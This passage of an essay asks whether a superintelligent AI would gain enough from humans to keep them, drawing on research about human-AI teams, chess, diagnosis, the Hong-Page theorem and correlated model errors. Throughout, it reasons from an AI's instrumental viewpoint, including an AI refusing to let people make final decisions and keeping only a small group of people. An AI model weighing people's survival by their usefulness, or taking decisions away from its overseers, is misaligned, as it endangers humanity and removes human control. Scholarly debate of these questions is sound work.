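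The Navier–Stokes case is the best support for it. Had Córdoba and Martínez Zoroa stopped work ten years earlier, OpenAI's model would have had less to build on in September 2026. It might have found the method on its own, later or with more work, or not at all. The invariant subspace result shows that another AI can sometimes supply the work a model builds on. Experiments on human–AI teams could partly answer what people still add when they work alongside a stronger system.

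The case for valuing future human thought looks stronger in subjects where no machine can check the answer. No program can certify that a novel is moving or a joke is funny, and a model that learned only from its own judgments of its jokes would have the same problem as *R-Zero*. If "moving" and "funny" mean moving and funny to people, then people are the only real check, and an AI that wanted to write for them would need them as readers. An AI with no interest in moving or amusing anyone wouldn't need readers, and it could check its ideas in physics or chemistry by running experiments.

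## Whether people add anything to a stronger AI

Premise 2 can hold even if the AI is better than people at everything. It requires people to make a positive *marginal contribution*, which means that the AI gets a better result with them than without them. For example, a proofreader who could never write a novel can still catch a novelist's spelling mistakes.

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* presents itself as a demonstration that people and AI need each other for real novelty, because its author developed it with Claude. The author says Claude made it possible to hold all the ideas in view at once, which is a good reason to think Claude helped the author. To support premise 2, the essay would have to be better than what Claude could have written alone, and the author doesn't make that comparison.

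For questions with right and wrong answers, the marginal contribution per question is

e × r − (1 − e) × h − c,

where e is the share of questions the AI would get wrong by itself, r is the chance that involving a person turns a wrong answer into a right one, and h is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The last term, c, is the cost of asking, waiting and checking, counted in right answers the AI could have produced in that time.

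Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. A person then corrects 30% of the 100 wrong answers but changes 2% of the 900 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of 30 − 18 = 12 right answers. If the AI could have used the time this took to answer ten more questions and get nine of them right, the person has added three right answers. Now suppose the AI improves until it gets 990 right, while the person's percentages stay the same. The person corrects three answers and makes about 20 wrong, and the AI misses out on about ten right answers it could have given in that time. It would therefore get about 27 more right answers by working alone.

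Waiting may be less of a drawback than this suggests, since an AI can work on something else until the reply comes. It can also reject bad advice. If it makes the final decision and judges advice well, h falls towards zero, and the question becomes whether e × r is greater than c. In most experiments on human–AI teams, the person makes the final decision, but a superintelligence would have little reason to accept that arrangement.

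### Chess

Chess is the best-known case of people improving a machine that could already beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

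People still added something to chess programs years after the best programs had overtaken them. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look more deeply at particular positions. He also noted that Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

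The advantage of human–AI teams over chess programs alone shrank as the programs improved and seems to have gone by the late 2010s, though no single match marks its end. According to If Anyone Builds It, a human–AI team now plays better than a person and worse than an AI. A player who copied the program's moves would do as well as the program, so a team can do worse only if the person overrules it. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a small human contribution is hard to see. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a person can't improve the results of a program that makes no mistakes when its opponents make none either.

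The amateurs in 2005 contributed mostly management, which machines can also do. For example, a copy of Claude coordinated the August work on the zeta function.

### Doctors with and without AI

*If Anyone Builds It* similarly claims that doctors who combine their knowledge with AI often do worse than the AI alone. A randomised trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, supports this. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with only ordinary reference sources and others with a language model as well. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

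One possible reason was that they didn't know how to use it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, then the model set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model alone averaged 87%, but its score was not significantly different from either team's. So a better way of working together closed most of the gap between clinicians and the model, but the teams didn't outperform the model alone. Each case also took a clinician more than ten minutes.

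The trial gives a reason to doubt that an AI with the last word would be safe from bad advice. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. The model seems to have been influenced by the diagnoses it had just read. An AI that wants outside opinions would need to form its own view before hearing them.

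The best medical evidence for premise 2 comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The study used 2,133 cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses that physicians had entered on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. A program then merged the ranked lists, so no physician or model made the final decision. It counted a first-place diagnosis fully, a second-place one as half, a third-place one as a third and so on, and gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on other cases.

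Adding physicians improved the results of the individual models and of all five models combined, even though four of the five outperformed the average physician. Physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. But these models missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, so physicians had many chances to help. If a newer model missed it in only 3% of cases, and a physician could still name it in a third of those, the physician would add one correct diagnosis per hundred cases. The true figure might be lower, because the cases a good model still gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too.

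The 2026 review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) found that clinicians using a model did not always outperform the model alone. Three of its studies measured time and showed no overall saving. It therefore seems fair to claim that doctors often do worse than the AI, but not that they always do.

### Experiments across many tasks

Medicine is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two partners alone. Compared with the better partner, the combination did 0.27 worse when people chose among fixed options and 0.19 better when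 they created something, such as a text or an image, although the gain rested on only 34 results and could have been chance.

For an argument about superintelligence, it matters more which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, combining them gained 0.46 over the better partner. When the AI was better, it lost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, both using an AI that was right 73% of the time:

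| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, and people who are bad at it don't. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision. The losses therefore show that people overrule a better adviser at the wrong times. Those people may still have known something useful, and an AI that made the final decision might have been able to use some of what they knew.

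These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative models in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and a model from a different company checked samples of the work. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that included AI alone, they again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

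People may also need practice with a particular AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that studies with such feedback had better results.

One recent experiment does find the kind of gain premise 2 depends on. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

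Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. These people gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Conversation seems to explain why the results differed, perhaps because people in the newer experiment could question the model and correct it.

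It isn't clear how much of this gain required a human. A person who asks a follow-up question gives the model another attempt and a new angle, but a second AI could do the same. Testing premise 3 would require comparing a human partner with an AI partner given the same amount of time. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and got 29% of these questions wrong, which again left many errors for a partner to help correct.

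On the other hand, Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people adapt to the models they work with, while the models don't yet adapt to them. Participants who were better at working out what information the AI had got more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. An AI with the same skill could ask each person only about things that person was likely to know, which would raise r and lower c.

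### Choosing what to investigate

People might be more likely to add something in research than in quizzes or diagnosis, because much of the skill in research is deciding what to try. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford tested this in 2024. They had experts and an AI system write ideas for research on the same topics in language modeling, then asked other experts to rate the ideas without knowing the source. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. When Si picked from the AI's ideas by hand, reviewers rated his selection somewhat higher overall than the ones the AI ranked highest, which suggests that human judgment added a little.

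In 2025 the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores for the AI's ideas dropped much more than those for the human ideas. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. The AI of the time had been better at proposing things that sounded new than at predicting what would work.

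That advantage may not have lasted. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently people and AI models choose experiments on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The person or model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every case. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

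Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, reaching the same score with less than half the computing. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and the 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the computing, and an expert's cost $9,123. These figures affect c directly, since an AI that asked an expert to design its experiments would pay about thirty times as much to reach the same result more slowly.

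The experts in TasteVal weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so it doesn't measure what an expert would have added to Opus 5.5. There are hints that an expert might have helped. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much a result varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models tested, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An expert could have told it to, but only once, and people are no longer needed for such simple advice after someone writes it down.

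The experts weren't more inventive on these problems either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final solutions by how far they departed from published methods. None of these solutions, and none of the experts', contained an essential part that was absent from the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered one of the parts.

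TasteVal gives models the problem and a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. Choosing the problem may be harder still. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

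This is some of the better evidence that people still contribute, but IdeaTaste's measure favours people. A proposal scores well by resembling what people went on to do, so an excellent idea that nobody had thought of would score badly. Human opinion is also a noisy standard. Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimated that other researchers would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. An AI with its own goals would care whether answering a question served those goals, and people have no obvious advantage in judging that.

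### Mistakes the AI doesn't know about

A defender of premise 2 can accept all of these averages and still argue that they are the wrong measure, because people might contribute nothing to thousands of ordinary problems and then catch one disastrous error. The most valuable errors to catch would be those in work the AI is confident about, since it would try to fix any it suspected. A computer-checked proof of the wrong theorem is a small example, because it passes every check the computer makes.

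This is hard to rule out, but the AI would need many consultations to benefit from it. Suppose that an AI makes an error of this kind once in 10,000 decisions, and that a person would catch a third of them. The AI can't tell which decisions to ask about, so it needs about 30,000 consultations for each error caught. If people also object to 1% of its sound decisions, it has to look into about 300 false alarms for each catch. This would be worthwhile only if preventing one error were worth more than the effort of all those consultations and checks. Few decisions are that important, but an AI's decision to rewrite its own goals or to do something irreversible to a planet might be.

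None of the experiments described here could have detected such help. At one catch per 30,000 decisions, a trial would need about 90,000 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI would also have to make the final decision, and researchers would have to judge who was right by what happened afterwards rather than by either party's opinion. A third group, in which a second AI did the checking with the same budget, would show whether the checker had to be human. A smaller study could collect cases where an AI was confidently wrong and ask people about them, mixed in with cases where it was right. This would estimate r and h, but not how often such errors occur.

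Even if people have shown that they can catch a stronger AI's mistakes, their usefulness might not last, because the AI can learn from those mistakes. Once people have caught the same kind of mistake a few times, the AI can train itself to avoid it or build a checker that looks for it. People would then have to keep finding new kinds of mistakes to stay useful.

A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer errors, and those that remained would be harder for people to spot. Its time would also be worth more. In the formula, each of these changes reduces the human contribution, which fits the results for chess, diagnosis and fake reviews. But the negative averages don't show that people would make a superintelligence worse, because they come mostly from people overruling a better partner, which a superintelligence could prevent. It seems more likely that people would add close to nothing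 on most problems, with a small chance of adding a lot. That chance depends on people making different mistakes from the AI, since someone with the same blind spot would approve the same error.

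## Whether novelty requires many separate minds

Defenders of premise 2 often argue that people must think differently from an AI, because each person has a separate brain and a separate life. A fisherman in Kerala and a tax lawyer in Oslo have met different problems and learned different ways to solve them, so they notice different things. On this view, a single vast mind would eventually run short of new ideas, and a million copies of it would do no better because they would all look for them in the same places.

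The most developed version of this view is Heylighen's "global brain", a network of people and machines from which he expects superintelligence to come. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he criticised the idea, discussed earlier by the philosopher David Chalmers, that an AI could become superhuman by repeatedly improving itself. Heylighen holds that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it depends on a constant, rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement.

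The argument is that novelty requires both contact with the world and many minds. An AI could get that contact without people, through cameras, laboratories and robots in many places. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nothing stops an AI from being spread across the globe or taking over much of the Internet. They suggest that copies which communicate perfectly may be better understood as parts of a whole than as separate individuals, so Heylighen's contrast between an individual and a society might not apply to AIs. They also report J. Storrs Hall's view that AIs would do best to specialise and trade with one another, and that a community of them could then improve quickly and outpace people.

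But the point about copies also partly supports Heylighen. If a million copies really are one whole, they may have the speed and memory of a million minds but only one outlook. Copies can become different as they do different work, and how much they differ matters more to premise 2 than whether we call them one mind or many.

### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for variety is about teams of people. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page concluded that a team picked at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individuals. Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), was that the best solvers tend to think alike, so they may not be very effective as a group.

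In the Hong-Page model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, some better than others. A solver is a rule that takes any starting solution and returns one at least as good. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. In everyday terms, three engineers are trying to improve a pump, and the table shows which design each engineer reaches from each starting design.

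| Starting design | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | B | A | B |
| B (50 points) | B | C | B |
| C (75 points) | D | C | C |
| D (100 points) | D | D | D |

Averaged over the four starting points, Ana scores 75 and the others 68.75 each, so Ana is the best engineer. A second Ana would add nothing, because she would get stuck at B too. If Ben joins Ana instead, they always reach D. From A, for example, Ana moves to B, Ben to C and Ana to D. Even Ben and Cleo, the two weaker engineers, average 81.25 together, which is more than any number of Anas would average.

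The theorem extends this to larger pools, under these conditions:

- everyone agrees how good each solution is, and no two solutions are equally good;
- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve it;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others;
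- solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result;
- there are unlimited copies of each solver.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty rolls pick a random team of fifty, which will almost certainly include all six solvers. Together, the six always reach the best solution, because one of them can improve on anything less. A second team consists of the fifty best solvers from 10,000 rolls. Solver 1 will come up far more than fifty times in those rolls, so this team is fifty copies of solver 1, which sometimes gets stuck. The probability that the random team does better approaches 1 as the number of rolls grows.

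Thompson thinks Hong and Page's theorem proves almost nothing. Technicalities aside, it assumes that a group always succeeds and a single solver sometimes fails, then compares the two. She also showed that the theorem was false as published, because Hong and Page had left out the condition that no two solutions are equally good. Nor can it help an employer, who has no clones to choose from. She writes that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, while ten people probably wouldn't.

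The objection about clones is weaker when the employer is an AI, which could staff a team with fifty copies of its best solver. But it could also give the copies different briefs, as a coordinating copy of Claude did in the August work on the zeta function. The theorem applies to AI copies only if they get stuck in the same places whatever brief they receive.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation has 2,000 positions in a ring, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver has a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as (3, 7, 11). It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new position is higher and stops when none of its steps helps. Teams of nine random solvers taking turns reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the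 nine best individual solvers, and the random team did better on 97.6% of 1,000 rings. The best solvers were similar to one another, and on one ring all nine used steps of both 4 and 12.

Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. As evidence, she showed that teams with the highest possible diversity, on Hong and Page's measure, did worse than a typical random team. Grim and colleagues answer that the measure is poor because it compares lists position by position, and so counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different. Teams they built to cover as many step lengths as possible clearly beat the random ones. Daniel Singer also attributes the result to diversity in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant,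 but values her discussion of randomisation.

The simulation has a different weakness. Because the heights are random, doing well on one ring gives a solver no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. Grim and colleagues tried smoother rings, where neighbouring positions have similar heights and skill carries over. Past a certain smoothness, the nine best solvers beat the nine random ones, though a wider choice of step lengths could put the random solvers ahead again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from another replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

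Even if the theorem is as trivial as Thompson says, the example of the engineers helps us judge premise 2. Cleo is different from Ana but doesn't help her, because Cleo never improves a design on which Ana is stuck. People could likewise be very different from an AI and no use to it. If people are instead like Ben, the AI needs only one of them. The theorem gives the AI a reason to keep one of every useful kind of thinker, which means keeping billions of people only if there are billions of useful kinds.

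### How many people would be enough?

How many separate minds an AI would need depends on what it wants from them. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that in earlier research, diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more in hard technical problems. Two simple models with assumed inputs illustrate how much the number can vary.

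In the *averaging* model, an AI wants an estimate, such as the chance that a dam will fail. It asks n advisers who are equally accurate and takes the average of their answers. If any two advisers' errors have correlation r, and σ² is the variance of a single adviser's error, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The group is therefore worth as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) advisers with independent errors. When n is large, this is close to 1/r.

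| Advisers | Assumed correlation | Worth in independent advisers |
|---|---|---|
| A million copies of an AI | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 people | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 people | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Eight billion people | 0.1 | 10 |

Real AI panels also lose most of their votes this way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula, they were worth 2.18 independent judges, and a second method gave 2.16. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

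The averaging model implies that a hundred people would be useful to the AI and that more would add little. It overstates how useful even the hundred would be, because it assumes they are as accurate as the AI. If a person's typical error is ten times the AI's, and people's errors are independent of the AI's, then combining the AI's estimate with the average of a hundred people's estimates, using the best possible weighting, reduces the AI's typical error by about 4%. Including all eight billion people reduces it by less than 5%.

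In the *best-idea* model, the AI wants only a single outstanding idea. Suppose each person independently has one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. The best idea is then expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 people, 4.9 with a million and 6.4 with eight billion. If value is proportional to quality, the extra people add little for their number, since eight million times as many people produce a best idea only twice as far above average. But some problems might require an extraordinary idea. If a problem needs one six standard deviations above the mean, 1,000 people have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, while eight billion can expect to produce about eight.

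So an AI would have reason to keep a few people if it wanted sound estimates, but many if it wanted a rare brilliant idea. Chakrabarti argues for keeping billions of people because a few of them may see what nobody else can, which depends on something like the best-idea model.

Similarity between copies also matters less in this model than in the averaging model. If ideas have correlation r, the best one's expected distance above average is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the best idea from a million copies would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, slightly better than the best from 1,000 independent people. In the averaging model, the same copies are equivalent to only two independent advisers. An AI can also have better ideas on average. If its average idea were 3.2 standard deviations above the human average, with the same spread, it could match the best of eight billion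 people in 1,000 independent tries. The case for keeping billions of people depends almost entirely on ideas about six standard deviations above average, and nobody knows whether the bell curve holds that far out.

The AI must also be able to recognise the best idea when it gets one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, since fifteen attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer. Still, the group often had a correct answer that was outvoted. In mathematics, mechanical checks can pick out one good proof among a million bad ones, but an AI might have no good way to choose among eight billion opinions on law or politics.

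### How alike AI systems are now

Researchers can measure how strongly errors correlate among people and among AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from competing companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

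The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster makes a large error in the same direction. That raises the correlation even between forecasters who reasoned independently. The human figure comes from other studies, so a fair comparison would need people's individual forecasts on the same 568 questions.

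Evidence from multiple-choice tests doesn't have this problem, because each question has several wrong answers. When models missed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency across hundreds of models, and it was stronger among more accurate ones. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. If more capable systems keep becoming more alike, an AI's peers may help it least on the questions it finds hardest.

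Similarity is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and collected 50 replies per request from each model. A program scored how similar the replies were, with 1 meaning identical. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company independently wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and a smaller group of replies used weaving.

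*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines these results. Replies to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity scores even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

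Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of replies about time mentioned a river. The other replies were more varied than two groups would suggest, comparing time to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, among other things. But replies about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are unusually repetitive or have learned a human habit.

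In 2024, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch found that GPT-4's product ideas were less varied than those of groups of people, but that prompting the model to work in steps brought their variety close to the human level. That same year, however, the Stanford team that compared AI and human research proposals had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct.

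Better prompts may change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the measured spread of the replies. With the best one, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the replies that could be sorted by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

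Conversation between AIs can make them more alike. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 AI agents with different personas discussed contested topics for ten rounds. In matching solo runs, each agent saw only its own earlier replies. Opinions became less varied even in the solo runs, but in 98 of 108 comparisons, the agents that talked to each other ended up less varied still. In 53 of the group runs, every agent that took a position finished on the same side. These were small models, and larger ones may be less prone to this. The result still suggests a problem for Sotala and Yampolskiy's society of copies, whose perfect communication could quickly remove any differences the copies had developed. An AI could avoid this by keeping some copies apart until each had reached its own conclusion.

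### Could an AI design minds unlike its own?

The AI might still be able to get its variety without people. If it could design the more varied minds that *If Anyone Builds It* predicts, premise 3 would fail for variety even if premise 2 held. The site does not explain how the AI would design them.

A copy of Ana with a different personality would still get stuck at B. To succeed where the designer fails, the new minds would probably need different training data, ways of learning or rewards, and perhaps to be raised in different simulated worlds. The designer's own limits might still get in the way. It might never think of the most useful differences, or, when judging the results, it might discard a good mind as broken because the mind's reasoning looked senseless.

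But an AI could make new minds without imagining each one first. Natural selection produced human minds without foresight, through variation and survival. An AI could vary its designs at random and test the resulting minds on problems it had failed to solve. If a strange mind solves one and the answer passes an independent check, the AI doesn't need to understand how the mind did it. The difficulty returns when there is no such check, because the AI then has to rely on its own judgement of which odd ideas are good.

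There is some evidence that deliberate variety works better than accidental variety. In Grim and colleagues' simulation, the teams built to cover the most step lengths beat the random teams. But the builders had an advantage because they knew there were only twelve step lengths, whereas nobody has a complete list of ways to think.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested variety in real AI systems, though small ones. Two agents with different set-ups could match or outperform sixteen identical ones. Their theory explains why so few might be enough. If each additional source of independent evidence supplies a fraction α of the information still missing, then after K sources the expected share still missing is at most

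(1 − α)^K.

If each independent source removes half of the remaining uncertainty, ten sources leave less than 0.1% of it. Sixteen agents that all reason the same way count as one source and could leave half. Changing only the agents' personas helped less, raising the score of sixteen agents voting on school mathematics problems from 89.7% to 92.1%.

Rival companies were trying to build good models and had no particular reason to make them different from one another's, so the similarity of their models doesn't show that designed variety is difficult. Spiro suggests that the shared errors come from overlapping training text, similar training on human ratings and similar internal structure. A designer that wanted variety could change all three. The shared text may be the hardest to replace, because almost everything written about the world comes from human minds with human blind spots. An AI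 would need other sources, such as its own experiments.

How much variety the AI would need among the minds it designs depends again on the purpose. In the averaging model, if people's errors have a correlation of r = 0.1, ten minds as accurate as people but with independent errors would together be as accurate as the whole human population. That is a modest target for a superintelligence. To find a single outstanding idea, the AI would need many more attempts that varied widely, and it would be harder to be sure that no human could think of something all its designs had missed.

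Researchers could test this directly now by asking an AI to design a set of training methods whose models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They could then compare those models with a group of people on problems the AI had failed to solve. If the models solved every problem the people did, the people would have added nothing the AI couldn't supply itself. Until an AI has built such models, people are the source of variety available to it, and a young AI might have good reason to use them. A mature AI might keep some people in case all its designs share a blind spot, but a small, varied group would provide most of that protection.

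### What happens to people's ideas when they use AI

An AI that consulted people would also influence them. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, while others could get one or several story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

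Barrett Anderson, Jash Hemant Shah and Max Kreminski reported a similar effect on brainstorming in the same year. Their 36 participants used either ChatGPT or a deck of cards with prompts for creative thinking. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, although each person's own ideas were no more repetitive. Someone using it could feel as inventive as ever without noticing that others were having similar ideas.

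The effect isn't inevitable. In a larger experiment with more than 800 participants, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people examples of other ideas before asking for their own. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied over time, though the individual ideas were no better. This may be because the AI ideas added to a pool that people were already sharing, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers turned to a single source instead of relying on themselves.

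Spiro looked for signs of AI influence among volunteers on Metaculus, a forecasting site, by comparing their predictions on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The volunteers' predictions moved towards the models' predictions, but Spiro found no clear effect of AI after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions.

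People and AI may have had similar blind spots even before people began talking to AI. Across five subject areas, Spiro found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' average errors and those forecasters made before ChatGPT. Five data points are too few to prove much. But a model that learns from human writing could well inherit human mistakes, and people would then catch fewer of its errors than we would expect from their separate experience.

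If heavy use of AI raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.3, eight billion people would be worth 3.3 independent advisers in the averaging model, instead of 10. The loss would be smaller in the best-idea model, where the expected best idea would fall from about 6.1 standard deviations to 5.4. The AI would lose more if people drew their ideas from it, because they would be giving it back its own ideas.

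The AI could limit the damage by asking people for their ideas before offering its own, but this wouldn't help with people who had already spent years using it. It might have to leave some people alone, and so give up the conversations in which people seem best able to help an AI. Human answers written without AI are already hard to collect. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small sample to compare with the models' answers, they left it out of their results because they suspected that AI had written most of it.

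## Whether people are a source of information that no simulation can replace

An AI could use people as advisers and adopt their good ideas, or it could simply observe them, as an entomologist observes ants. People don't have to be clever, or free of the AI's blind spots, to be worth observing. An AI that gained nothing from human advice might therefore still keep people to study. The obvious objection is to premise 3, because the AI might learn just as much from simulations or records of people.

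*AI Needs Us?* argues at length that it could not. In outline:

1. A superintelligence wants to learn as much as it can.
2. Its model of people is only a map, and the one complete map of a territory is the territory itself.
3. The shortest full description of a human life may be as long as the life.
4. There may be no shortcut to the future of human society, so the only way to find out what people will do is to let them do it.
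5. Tiny errors in a simulation would grow until the simulated people no longer behaved like the real ones.
6. A simulation accurate enough to be useful would contain conscious beings, and switching it off would kill them.
7. So an AI that destroyed humanity would lose knowledge it could not get any other way.

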